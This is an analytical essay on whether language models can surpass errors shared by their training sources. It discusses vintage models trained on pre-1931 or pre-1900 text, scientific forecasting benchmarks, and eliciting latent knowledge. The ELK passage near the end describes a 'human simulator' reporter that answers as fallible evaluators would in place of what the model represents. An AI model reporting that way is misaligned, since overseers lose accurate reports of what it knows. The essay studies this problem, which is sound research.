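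A history of a revolution may take the price of bread in a given month from a baker's accounts, so if the accounts had been different, the history would give a different price. But its claim that expensive bread caused the revolution depends on the historian's view of why people revolt. A history based on other histories is even less grounded in the facts, like the books that copied the date of the flood from one another.

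In a scientific paper, the results depend on what the instruments measured, but the introduction and discussion depend mostly on the theory the researchers had in mind. The methods section only partly describes what the researchers did. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives examples such as "overnight" and "washed thoroughly", which mean something definite only to people who know the laboratory's habits.

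Even the numbers in a scientific paper depend partly on choices the paper doesn't record. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) describes AI agents trying to reproduce thirteen astronomy papers. Eleven of the papers were ambiguous enough that there was more than one way to repeat the analysis. For one paper studied more closely, twelve workable analyses gave values from about 7,000 to 11,500 light years for the same length, and one matched the published 8,800. So complete information about the stars wouldn't be enough for a model to predict the published number, which also depends on which analysis the astronomers used.

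### How grounded text corrects beliefs

Airline timetables, for example, are grounded text that counts against the belief that the Earth is flat, though they never mention it. On the map that many flat-Earth believers use, which has the North Pole at its centre, Sydney is about 25,700 km from Santiago in Chile, so an airliner flying at 900 km/h would need nearly 29 hours. On a globe the distance is 11,300 km, and the timetables give about 13 hours.

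A model can make a fair estimate of the flight time for each of the 499,500 possible routes between a thousand airports by storing two coordinates per airport on a globe, instead of storing every time separately. A flat map needs just as many coordinates, plus a correction for each long southern route. Representing the Earth as round therefore helps a model predict timetables, even if it still predicts flat-Earth claims on flat-Earth forums.

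Mortality tables can provide evidence against a remedy in the same way. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain fever die, with or without the remedy, but doctors believe the remedy halves the death rate. A predictor that follows the doctors' belief assigns each treated patient a 15% chance of dying, and its loss is on average 0.10 bits per patient higher than that of a predictor that assigns 30%. Over a hospital's records of 1,000 treated patients, the difference is about 104 bits.

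However, the tables could also support the belief. Suppose the doctors gave the remedy mainly to mild cases, 10% of whom died, and left the severe cases untreated, half of whom died. A model that predicts these tables as well as possible will give treated patients a lower chance of dying, although the remedy does nothing. It can predict who dies without knowing what the remedy does. To learn whether the remedy works, it would need other text, such as notes on how ill each patient was on arrival.

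### When the facts leave no mark

There is no grounded text about some beliefs because nobody has tested them. If every house in a village has a bottle buried under the doorstep to keep out bad luck, there are no records of how people fared without one. Knowing whether the bottles work would not help a model predict anything the villagers wrote.

Researchers have tested other beliefs but published only some of the results. Suppose that a remedy has a 50% chance of working, and that a trial reports success 80% of the time if it works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If researchers publish every trial, a single result provides 0.48 bits of information about whether the remedy works. If they publish only the successes, every published result is the same and provides no information. The number of published trials might still be informative, but only to someone who knew how many the researchers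 had run.

Actual publishing is somewhere between these cases. According to *Scaling Science* (2026), researchers often leave out negative results and unexplained observations to give a paper a coherent story. This weakens premise 5 in particular, because unexplained observations are the ones most likely to contradict what everybody believes. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that more training on published papers can't restore what publishing has filtered out. They cite a 2016 experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on failed chemical syntheses from unpublished records. The model chose conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. The failed syntheses contained useful facts that a model trained only on published papers would have missed.

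Finally, scientists may record a measurement faithfully but interpret it using a theory that the measurement contradicts. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which no crystal could produce according to the accepted theory. The chemist Linus Pauling explained it as several ordinary crystals grown together. Bisht and colleagues think that a statistical model would probably have discarded the finding because it disagreed with the training text. That seems too strong, because the pattern itself had been measured, and if Pauling's explanation needed a new adjustment for each new sample, a model would eventually save bits by dropping it. But with only a few samples in print, Pauling's explanation might well have taken fewer bits.

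### What scientists do not write down

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for 45 years, and Simon Thorne, a computer scientist, argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) that much of what scientists know is written down late or never. They say scientific knowledge starts as talk within small groups of experts. Language models learn from the text that comes later, so they learn the part that has been settled.

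One of Collins and Thorne's examples is an early carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built it from circuit diagrams usually stood its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a group that had a working laser copied its layout and mounted the capacitor upside down above the top electrode. This kept a connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential. For a while, the lead's length determined whether a laser worked but hardly affected what anyone wrote, so knowing about it would have been almost useless for predicting text. Written accounts later included the detail. Collins and Thorne accept that this often happens, but say that new unwritten knowledge keeps arriving.

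Collins and Thorne's main example is less convincing as an argument about truth. Collins sent several gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper by a physics professor, which claimed that the standard detectors could not work. They declined to study it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised it as a typical anti-relativity paper. Collins and Thorne treat such judgements as unwritten knowledge that models lack. But the physicists would have had the same reasons if the professor had been right. Their knowledge was of what the field takes seriously, and a model that acquired it would predict physicists better without necessarily knowing more about gravity.

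Collins and Thorne also tested 20 language models in April 2025 on a new version of the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three boxes, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining box doubles the chance of winning a car. In the new version, the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching. The ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne kept all considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car.

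They conclude that models succeed on questions people have already discussed in writing and fail on new ones. The test is too small to support this, since they discarded four of the 14 human replies. Its question is also unclear about which prize the survivor wants. A later result in mathematics counts against the conclusion too. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, that people found with the AI model Fable in July 2026. No earlier text contained it. But anyone can check the counterexample with a short calculation, which can't be done for the unwritten habits that make a laser work.

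In a follow-up, *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked models to write up an invented discovery involving a neutron star of ten solar masses. Only one or two pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none pointed out that the detector in question could not have picked up the event. But the mass limit is in ordinary textbooks, so it can't be an example of unwritten knowledge. The models may just have been following the prompt.

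Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Collins and Thorne, but other work suggests that some unwritten knowledge can be recovered:

- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, use Collins's own classification of unwritten knowledge. Their system rebuilds the code behind machine-learning papers by studying the code of related papers and by running its attempts to see what goes wrong. On 40 papers, its results came within about 10% of the official ones on average.
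- *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that a language model given the conversations of expert tutors could put their unwritten knowledge into words. Its descriptions led to better responses to students' mistakes than the experts' own descriptions did.

Both systems had material missing from the finished papers, either working code or a record of experts in conversation. This fits Collins and Thorne's view of where the knowledge is, but counts against the idea that models can't use it. Chuma and colleagues still agree with them about knowledge that belongs to a whole community. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026), about planning a particle detector with AI, found a similar gap. Much of what experienced physicists know about failures and difficult calibrations is unpublished, so the AI was like "an unusually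 well-read but inexperienced newcomer".

### Predicting results before they appear

If scientific papers contain enough grounded text, a model trained on them should be able to predict the results of experiments it has never read about. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt et al., 2024) tested this with a benchmark called BrainBench. It pairs each of 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result, such as an increase instead of a decrease. Neuroscientists had to say which version was real. A model's choice was the version on which it had the lower loss per token.

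The 15 models averaged 81.4% accuracy, and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4%. Counting only answers from the fifth of neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on each item raised the human score to 66.2%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the models showed no sign of having memorised the abstracts and did no better on those from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online as drafts. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained from scratch on two decades of neuroscience papers also matched or beat the experts.

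The models did much worse when they had only the sentences containing the result, so they must also have been using the background and methods. But they probably weren't reasoning from the method to the result as a scientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also did very well. Luo and colleagues suspect that predicting neuroscience depends on combining many noisy signals. In tasks like this, a model can beat every individual writer because the writers' errors are independent.

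BrainBench is good evidence for the weak conclusion, but it provides little evidence about shared errors, for two reasons. First, the right answer is whatever the journal printed, so knowing what neuroscientists tend to publish would help as much as knowing about brains. Second, scientists write the background of an abstract after they have the result, so its wording may hint at what they found. A test of the strong conclusion would need results that contradicted the whole field, or a model trained only on text from before the field discovered its mistake.

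Models do less well when they have to produce the answer themselves. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) contains 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, many of which required a number or an explanation. Models answered 14–26% correctly and experts about 20%. The experts knew which results they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however sure they were. On BrainBench, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy, perhaps because Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the loss instead of asking the models how sure they were.

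Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested models on scientific advances rather than single experiments. They turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions about whether each would happen, by what method, and when. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79.2% of the time. On whether an advance would happen by a given date, none of the six models scored above 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also tended to predict later dates than the actual ones.

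The difference makes sense if the method depends largely on how nature works, while the date also depends on funding, luck and effort. Earlier papers contain a lot about how nature works but little about those other factors. The yes-or-no questions may also be a poor test of forecasting, because GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on advances from before the end of its training data. Given the same evidence, people scored 73% and the older model GPT-4o scored 52.5%. That comparison covered only advances in AI, and many had already happened when the people answered, although they were supposed to skip any they recognised.

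*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing predictions against nature. It gave AI agents up to eight hours to rank laboratory experiments by outcome from their descriptions. The experiments in a task might be, for example, thirteen versions of a reaction that differ in one ingredient. Sixteen tasks used unpublished experiments, so the agents could not have found the answers in any text, and no journal had selected the results. Twelve of the thirteen agents ranked these experiments better than chance. Post-training and web searches may have helped, but much of the agents' knowledge must have come from what people had written about other experiments.

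On the 100 tasks from published work, the best agent's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measurements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. The agents agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). We would expect this if they had all learned the same mistaken assumptions from the literature, and Tu and colleagues found that the agents often assumed an outcome would rise or fall steadily with some quantity. However, the researchers had tried to exclude experiments that follow such a simple trend, so an assumption that may work well in most laboratories was bound to do badly on this benchmark.

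## Models trained only on old books, where the sources shared the errors

If every scientist today shares a mistaken assumption, nobody can yet tell whether a model's answer about it is right. Past mistakes are easier to use, because we know what people believed in 1900 and which of those beliefs were false. A vintage language model is trained only on text published before a chosen date, so we can test it on questions that all of its sources would have got wrong. This makes it the most direct way to test the strong conclusion.

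A modern model can't take this test, because its training text contains the corrections as well as the mistakes. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a model to answer as if it were 1900 doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later years. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an open model with 20 billion parameters on pairs of rival explanations, such as Shechtman's new kind of crystal and Pauling's ordinary crystals grown together. The model had to pick the one that reinterpreted the facts. It was right 87% of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48% when arbitrary labels replaced them, and guessing would score 50%. Relativity was the one case it still got right every time, because its formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. There were only 60 trials of each kind, but the model seems to have been remembering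 who turned out to be right.

### talkie and TypewriterLM

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. To check the cutoff, they measured talkie's loss, in bits per byte, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off.

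This is evidence that the cutoff mostly worked, but it has little bearing on the strong conclusion, because people in 1930 weren't mistaken about the events of 1955, which hadn't happened yet. A programming test comes closer to measuring whether talkie can exceed its corpus, since nobody before 1931 had written Python. With a few example programs in the prompt, talkie could write some very simple new ones. Given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had applied the idea of undoing an operation to something none of its writers knew about, but it didn't have to overcome any false beliefs they held about Python.

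Some later text also got into the corpus. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from the New Deal. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the 13-billion-parameter version can reproduce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's output expresses doubt that there will be a second world war. Sounding like someone from 1930 therefore doesn't prove that a model's corpus contains no later text.

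Levine and colleagues hoped to release a larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They do not seem to have done so. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter about keeping out later influences in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. When they trained it to answer questions, they allowed only answers made of words from a pre-1913 source passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". On 2,344 events from Wikipedia, TypewriterLM's loss also rose around the cutoff, while a modern Llama model's loss stayed roughly flat.

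They also asked the models about the events. One version of TypewriterLM gave correct information about 0.6% of the events after 1913, and for 0.1% it also gave the right year. The researchers traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in how they had dated their sources. Library records often date a journal by its first issue, so a journal founded before 1913 could bring much later volumes into the training data.

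Neither team reports a test on questions that everyone before the cutoff got wrong.

### Relativity and GPT-1900

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), a public conversation in India, training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. TIME (2025) reported an earlier version, in which the system would have only the information that Einstein had. Hassabis meant this as a test of whether AI has all the mental abilities of people, and expected that no system would pass for some years.

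This test of the strong conclusion is too hard, because a model could be right where its sources were wrong without inventing a whole theory. For example, it might only need to predict that starlight bends more near the sun than Newton's theory implies. The test is also slightly too easy, because Einstein had already published part of the answer by 1911, including the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.

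Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a similar test with an earlier cutoff. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, and looked for signs of quantum mechanics and relativity. Before the model received any feedback from modern models, it favoured classical physics concepts over the later, correct ones. After further training on physics texts of the period, it favoured the classical concepts even more.

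This result bears most directly on the strong conclusion and counts against it. If old physics books contained enough evidence against classical physics, and the model could use that evidence, training on more of these books should have moved it towards the later concepts. Instead, it became better at predicting what physicists of the time would write, as we would expect if it had mainly learned their beliefs.

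Hla then used reinforcement learning, with a modern model judging the answers, and got some partial successes. A Chinese newspaper report, 张's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), describes one of the better answers. Asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model failed on most questions, and its answers often imitated the language of old texts without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were related.

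Hla's own reading of the successes is cautious, and there are good reasons for this:

- The judge knew modern physics. Each time a judge prefers one answer to another, it can pass on up to one bit of information, and one bit is enough to say whether the classical or the quantum answer is right.
- The example answers that taught GPT-1900 to follow instructions also came from a modern model, as Luo and colleagues point out.
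- According to 张, the prompts included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which dates from after 1900 and leads almost directly to the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.
- Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and plenty of old books discuss this theory. An answer about separate pulses might owe more to Newton than to the evidence in the prompt.

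### A medieval astronomer

De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, tried to limit a model to astronomy from before Copernicus, when nearly all European astronomers placed a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. The first experiment used a tiny model of 110 million parameters. It learned English from 2,851 books with the astronomy filtered out, then trained on works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, filtered to remove references to a sun-centred system. De Bernardis had it continue each of 112 openings 15 times and used a modern model to label the results.

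The model mentioned the Earth moving in 5.7% of its continuations. One contained the phrase "the whole earth moves on its axis", but the text around it made little sense. The model never developed a stable sun-centred account.

Before it trained on astronomy, the same model mentioned a moving Earth more often, in 8.3% of continuations. If it had worked out the Earth's motion from Ptolemy's evidence, it should have mentioned this more often after the training. The mentions more likely came from chance combinations of words, or from passages that the filters missed. The general books included fairly recent ones, and Aristotle and Ptolemy both discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it.

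Training on geocentric astronomy also did not make the model more geocentric. The share of continuations that were clearly geocentric fell from 3.3% to 1.9%, while the ambiguous share rose from 41% to 55%. The model had picked up the cautious phrasing of medieval scholars, such as "it would seem", but its continuations did not consistently favor one view.

In the second experiment, De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model with about 7 billion parameters, on the same astronomy texts. This tested how old text changes a model's output. It couldn't test discovery, because Qwen had certainly already learned modern astronomy.

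| Qwen2.5-7B | Geocentric | Heliocentric | Premodern manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.2% | 21.4% | about a third |
| After 500 steps | 14.6% | 5.0% | 64.5% |
| After 1,000 steps | 15.9% | 2.7% | 65.4% |

A continuation counted as premodern in manner if it explained the sky with things like celestial spheres and epicycles, whether or not it said that the Earth stood still. Almost all geocentric continuations were of this kind, so

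$$P(\text{geocentric}) \approx P(\text{geocentric} \mid \text{premodern}) \times P(\text{premodern})$$

Fine-tuning hardly changed the first factor on the right, which stayed at 23–24%, but it roughly doubled both the second factor and the share of geocentric answers. In line with the persona hypothesis, De Bernardis concludes that fine-tuning mainly made Qwen write like a premodern astronomer more often, rather than making that astronomer more geocentric.

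Fine-tuning also changed what Qwen wrote within the premodern manner. Among premodern continuations, the share in which the Earth moved fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, and most of the difference went to answers that took no clear position rather than to the false view.

### False successes and false failures

Leaks of later text and modern judges can make a vintage model look as if it has discovered something. Even a very small leak may be enough. If 0.001% of talkie's 260 billion tokens came from after 1930, that would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 26 novels' worth. A single physics textbook from 1935 could supply many of the answers. 张 reports that talkie sometimes answered questions from the 1950s correctly, and a correct answer about physics could also have come from leaked text.

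Even if the strong conclusion is true, a model can fail for other reasons, most obviously because these models are weak. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on events from before the models' cutoffs and on hard science questions from school exams, where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Past events recalled with the right year | Hard school science questions |
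|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 35.6% |

A small modern model, Qwen3-4B, scored 51.6% on the same science questions. Some of the difference comes from the questions' modern wording and subjects, but a model that does no better than guessing at school science was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics. GPT-1900's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a much better model trained on the same books would do.

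Poor scans make the problem worse, because the software that turns photographs of old pages into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on ordinary scanned text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software reads the pages more accurately, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which can then leak into the training data.

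### Evidence that was not in the books

Even a perfect predictor would fail to correct an error if the books didn't contain enough evidence against it. In 1911, the best astronomical evidence against Newton's theory was Mercury's orbit, which turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicts. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. A predictor could store that number as a correction in fewer than ten bits, and general relativity takes far more than ten bits to state. For Mercury's orbit alone, the shortest account of the data in 1911 was therefore Newton's theory plus that correction.

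Zahavy (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs can't jump* that data on gravity were too scarce for anyone to have reached general relativity by looking for the theory that best compresses observations. He also claims that language models are structurally incapable of the leap Einstein made. The scarcity of data doesn't establish this, since it would hold back any predictor, however it worked. The books also contained another kind of clue, a conflict between two theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while Einstein's 1905 theory rules out any influence faster than light. A model might detect this conflict, but resolving it would help it very little in predicting the text of 1911.

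Copernicus is a more encouraging case for compression, up to a point. In Ptolemy's system, each planet has a circle whose timing follows the sun, so the same yearly motion is repeated for every planet. Copernicus replaced these with one motion, the Earth's. But Tycho Brahe later proposed that the planets go round the sun while the sun goes round a fixed Earth. His system avoids the same repetition and gives the same positions in the sky, so you can't tell from a table of planetary positions, however long, whether the Earth moves.

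A false theory can describe the data well if its error doesn't affect what was measured. Ptolemy thought that we see by rays that leave the eye. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that ancient optics described refraction quite accurately despite such mistakes. Light follows the same path in either direction, so records of its angles could not have revealed Ptolemy's error.

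A fair test therefore needs errors that texts of the time already contained evidence against. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a theory of where to look, placing discoveries in a small set of conjectures that the data make more plausible than noise without settling whether they are true. A vast number of falsehoods lie outside this set. The paper also derives a limit on how many discoveries a model can make for each false conjecture of the same kind, so a test has to count wrong guesses as well as right ones.

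### An experiment that would decide it

A good test question for a model with talkie's cutoff would be what the nucleus of a nitrogen atom contains. In 1930, physicists thought it contained 14 protons and 7 electrons, or 21 particles, but measurements of nitrogen's spectrum published in 1929 implied that the number was even. Physicists noticed the conflict but didn't have the right answer, 7 protons and 7 neutrons, until after the discovery of the neutron in 1932.

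Historians of science would need to find perhaps a hundred such questions before anyone trained a model. On each one, the writers before the cutoff should all have been wrong, and some causally grounded text, such as these spectra, should be evidence against their answer. Researchers could then train two models on the same corpus, but remove the documents containing that evidence from one model's copy. If the model trained with the evidence gave the right answers a higher probability, the evidence would be the likely reason, because leaked modern text would help both models about equally.

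The researchers could test for leaks directly by asking about later facts that nobody could have worked out, such as which country won the 1950 football World Cup. A model with a clean cutoff should do no better than guess. They would also need models of several sizes, and should draw conclusions only from those that can solve exercises in physics textbooks from before the cutoff. Otherwise, a failure might mean only that the model can't do physics.

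Researchers should measure the probabilities of answers before any post-training, which avoids modern judges and suits vintage models better. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Vintage models did best among the open models when the team compared the probabilities of different answers, but they could not compete with commercial models at writing their own answers. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie got 44% right before post-training and 25% after it. The test should compare the right answer with several new but wrong answers to each question, such as 16 particles for nitrogen, rather than with only one error.

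Each question should also come in two forms. The first is the start of a textbook passage on the nucleus, where the best prediction may be the accepted error. The second is the start of a report on a new measurement, where the result depends on the nucleus itself. If the right answer became more probable only in the measurement reports, the model would have learned something its writers didn't know but would still repeat their mistake when writing a textbook. If the right answer became more probable in both forms, and only when the corpus included the contrary evidence, that would be strong evidence for the strong conclusion. If large models that could do the physics of their time still gave the shared error a higher probability than the right answer in both forms, the strong conclusion would probably be false for text of this kind.

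This would be expensive because each pair of corpora requires training models from scratch, and the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cheaper first step would be to use artificial worlds with hidden laws, which Shalyt and colleagues also propose as a test of AI systems. Researchers could fill such a world with simulated scientists who all believe the same false law, then vary how many of their records contradict it. They could measure how much contrary evidence a model needs before it stops using the false law to make predictions, though they would still have to check whether real libraries contain that much.

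## From what a model represents to what it says

Even if a model trained on text from before 1931 worked out from the spectra that a nitrogen nucleus contains an even number of particles, its best prediction of the number in a 1930 textbook would still be 21. Premise 6 holds that developers can make what the model represents determine what it says. To do that, they have to add something that pretraining doesn't supply.

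Role-play gives some idea of how much a model's statements can differ from what it represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as characters such as Darwin. The model readily asserted false claims its characters would have believed, such as that an ether carries light waves. The researchers scored statements with a truth probe, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning raised the score of these false claims by only 0.05, to 0.43, while truths that the characters also accepted scored 0.86. When the researchers made the model assert one of the false claims and then challenged it, it stood by the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for the truths. It often withdrew the claim while staying in character.

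Llama had learned modern science, so the truths it still represented were ones that many writers of its training text had stated. After more thorough character training, the model defended 62% of the period falsehoods, and the probe scored them as closer to true. The gap between what the model represented and what it said narrowed partly because its representations had moved toward the falsehoods. Training a model to speak in a certain way can therefore change what it represents.

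### Asking for a wiser writer

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever's remedy was to ask the model, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" He granted that no such person may exist, but thought a good enough predictor could work out from data about ordinary people how such a person would behave.

A model might imitate the best writer it has learned about, or it might extrapolate beyond that writer. For example, if we sorted the people who write about a question into four levels of expertise, the model might continue whatever trend it finds across them for another four levels.

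| How answers change with expertise | Share who are right, from least to most expert | Trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| Careless slips become rarer | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% | Close to 100% |
| Experts are starting to see through a popular error | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 80% |
| Everyone shares the error | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Education spreads the error | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0% |

When people's errors are careless slips, extrapolation adds little because imitating the best writers already gets 90%. Sutskever's idea works best when experts are starting to recognize an error. Most of the top experts are still wrong, but a model that continued the trend away from the error would be right. Some writers already had the right answer, though, so this doesn't show that a model can be more truthful than everyone whose text it learned from. If everyone shares the error, the model has no such trend to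 continue.

Extrapolation can also increase error. In 1890, a physics professor was more likely to believe in the ether than a farmer who had never heard of it, so an imaginary genius extrapolated from the two would have been even surer of it.

A defender could say that the model should extrapolate how wise people think rather than what they conclude. Wiser writers check more sources and notice more contradictions, so a simulated sage might notice that the spectra contradict the textbook. That is possible, but the model itself would have to notice the contradiction, and a prompt can only call on abilities that pretraining has already produced. The corpus also contains no text by such a sage, so training never corrected the model's guesses about what one would write.

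Direct tests are scarce. The "helpful" prompt in TruthfulQA, which features a careful Professor Smith, mostly made GPT-3 decline to answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) turns the idea into a training method in which the model trains under evaluators of varying quality, and developers then ask it to answer for an ideal evaluator that was absent from training. The model can extrapolate from the differences between evaluators, but if the best evaluators make the same mistake as the worst, those differences won't help it correct that mistake.

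### The human-simulator problem

Developers could instead use post-training to make the model answer carefully and honestly. They would reward true answers to questions they can check, and hope that the model stays truthful on the rest. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this might fail.

In their version of the diamond-and-camera example, developers add a "reporter" to the model that predicts the footage. The reporter answers questions using the predictor's internal workings, and developers train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Training could produce either a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor represents into words, or a "human simulator", which answers with what a person who saw the same footage would conclude. Wherever people judge correctly, the two give identical answers and have identical loss.

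They differ when even experts make mistakes. A program can find a name in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the name, and repeating. Programmers used to find the middle by adding the first and last positions and halving the sum. In a list of more than about a billion entries, the sum can be too large for an ordinary 32-bit number, and the program fails. This bug was in a respected textbook and Java's standard library for years, and few programmers knew of it before 2006.

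Suppose that in 2000 someone had trained a model to classify programs as correct or incorrect, using the judgements of experienced engineers. Both reporters would have rejected a program that never stops. If the model represented the standard search program's problem with large sums, the direct translator would have labelled that program incorrect. The human simulator would have labelled it correct, as the engineers would have.

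If the training examples included 20 such programs, all with the engineers' mistaken label, training would favour the simulator. With each reporter 99% sure of its answers, the translator's loss on those 20 programs would be about 133 bits higher than the simulator's. Christiano and colleagues argue, without numbers, that if the people ever make mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it copies them.

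Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two theorems about this. They call a system robustly capable if it earns the most reward possible under any change of conditions. They show in one theorem that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system answers as the evaluator would. An error that all raters share is usually learnable, while one rater's random slips are not. This theorem is therefore a serious problem for the strong conclusion but a much smaller one for the weak conclusion.

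The other theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any robustly capable system over another, it may produce the simulator. The theorem proves that this risk exists but doesn't establish how likely it is. Real training may well favor some systems over others, and Christiano and colleagues think it plausible at first sight that a reporter would use the understanding the predictor already has. They don't know which reporter training would produce.

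Some proposals try to make training favor a truthful reporter over the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that pairs a situation where the diamond is safe with one where it has been stolen and the camera hacked to hide the theft. The footage is the same in both, so the human simulator gives the same answer, and developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter might earn that reward by changing its answers based on something unrelated to the diamond.

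### Telling a belief from a fact

To tell users something that everyone disbelieves, a model has to distinguish what people believe from what is true. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on this with 13,000 questions. Some took the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the right answer is yes whether or not X is true. When X was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%.

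The models did much better with other people's beliefs than with the user's. For newer models, accuracy on false beliefs was 95% for questions about a third person and 62.6% for questions about the user. According to Nature Asia's (2025) press release on the study, the models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief.

A newer study suggests that the models can distinguish what a person believes from what is true, but answer whether a claim is true when asked whether the person believes it. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models the same kind of question with 18 different expressions of belief. Accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points higher with "I seriously doubt". For ordinary verbs such as "believe"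 and "think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%.

Frontier models have also improved at tracking who believes what. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a strict score, which requires a model to get every version of a question right. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, while people score 87.5.

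These results fit badly with the idea that models contain only a record of people's beliefs. Such a model should easily confirm what a user has just said, but these models' answers varied with whether the claim was true. However, post-training teaches models to correct misconceptions, and the benchmark uses claims whose truth is well known, so the models may have been comparing the user's belief with what everyone else believes.

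### Reading truth from activations

Researchers might avoid relying on what a model says by using a probe to read the answer from its internal activity. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to work on image recognition in 2018. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a language model's internal activity to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on negated sentences.

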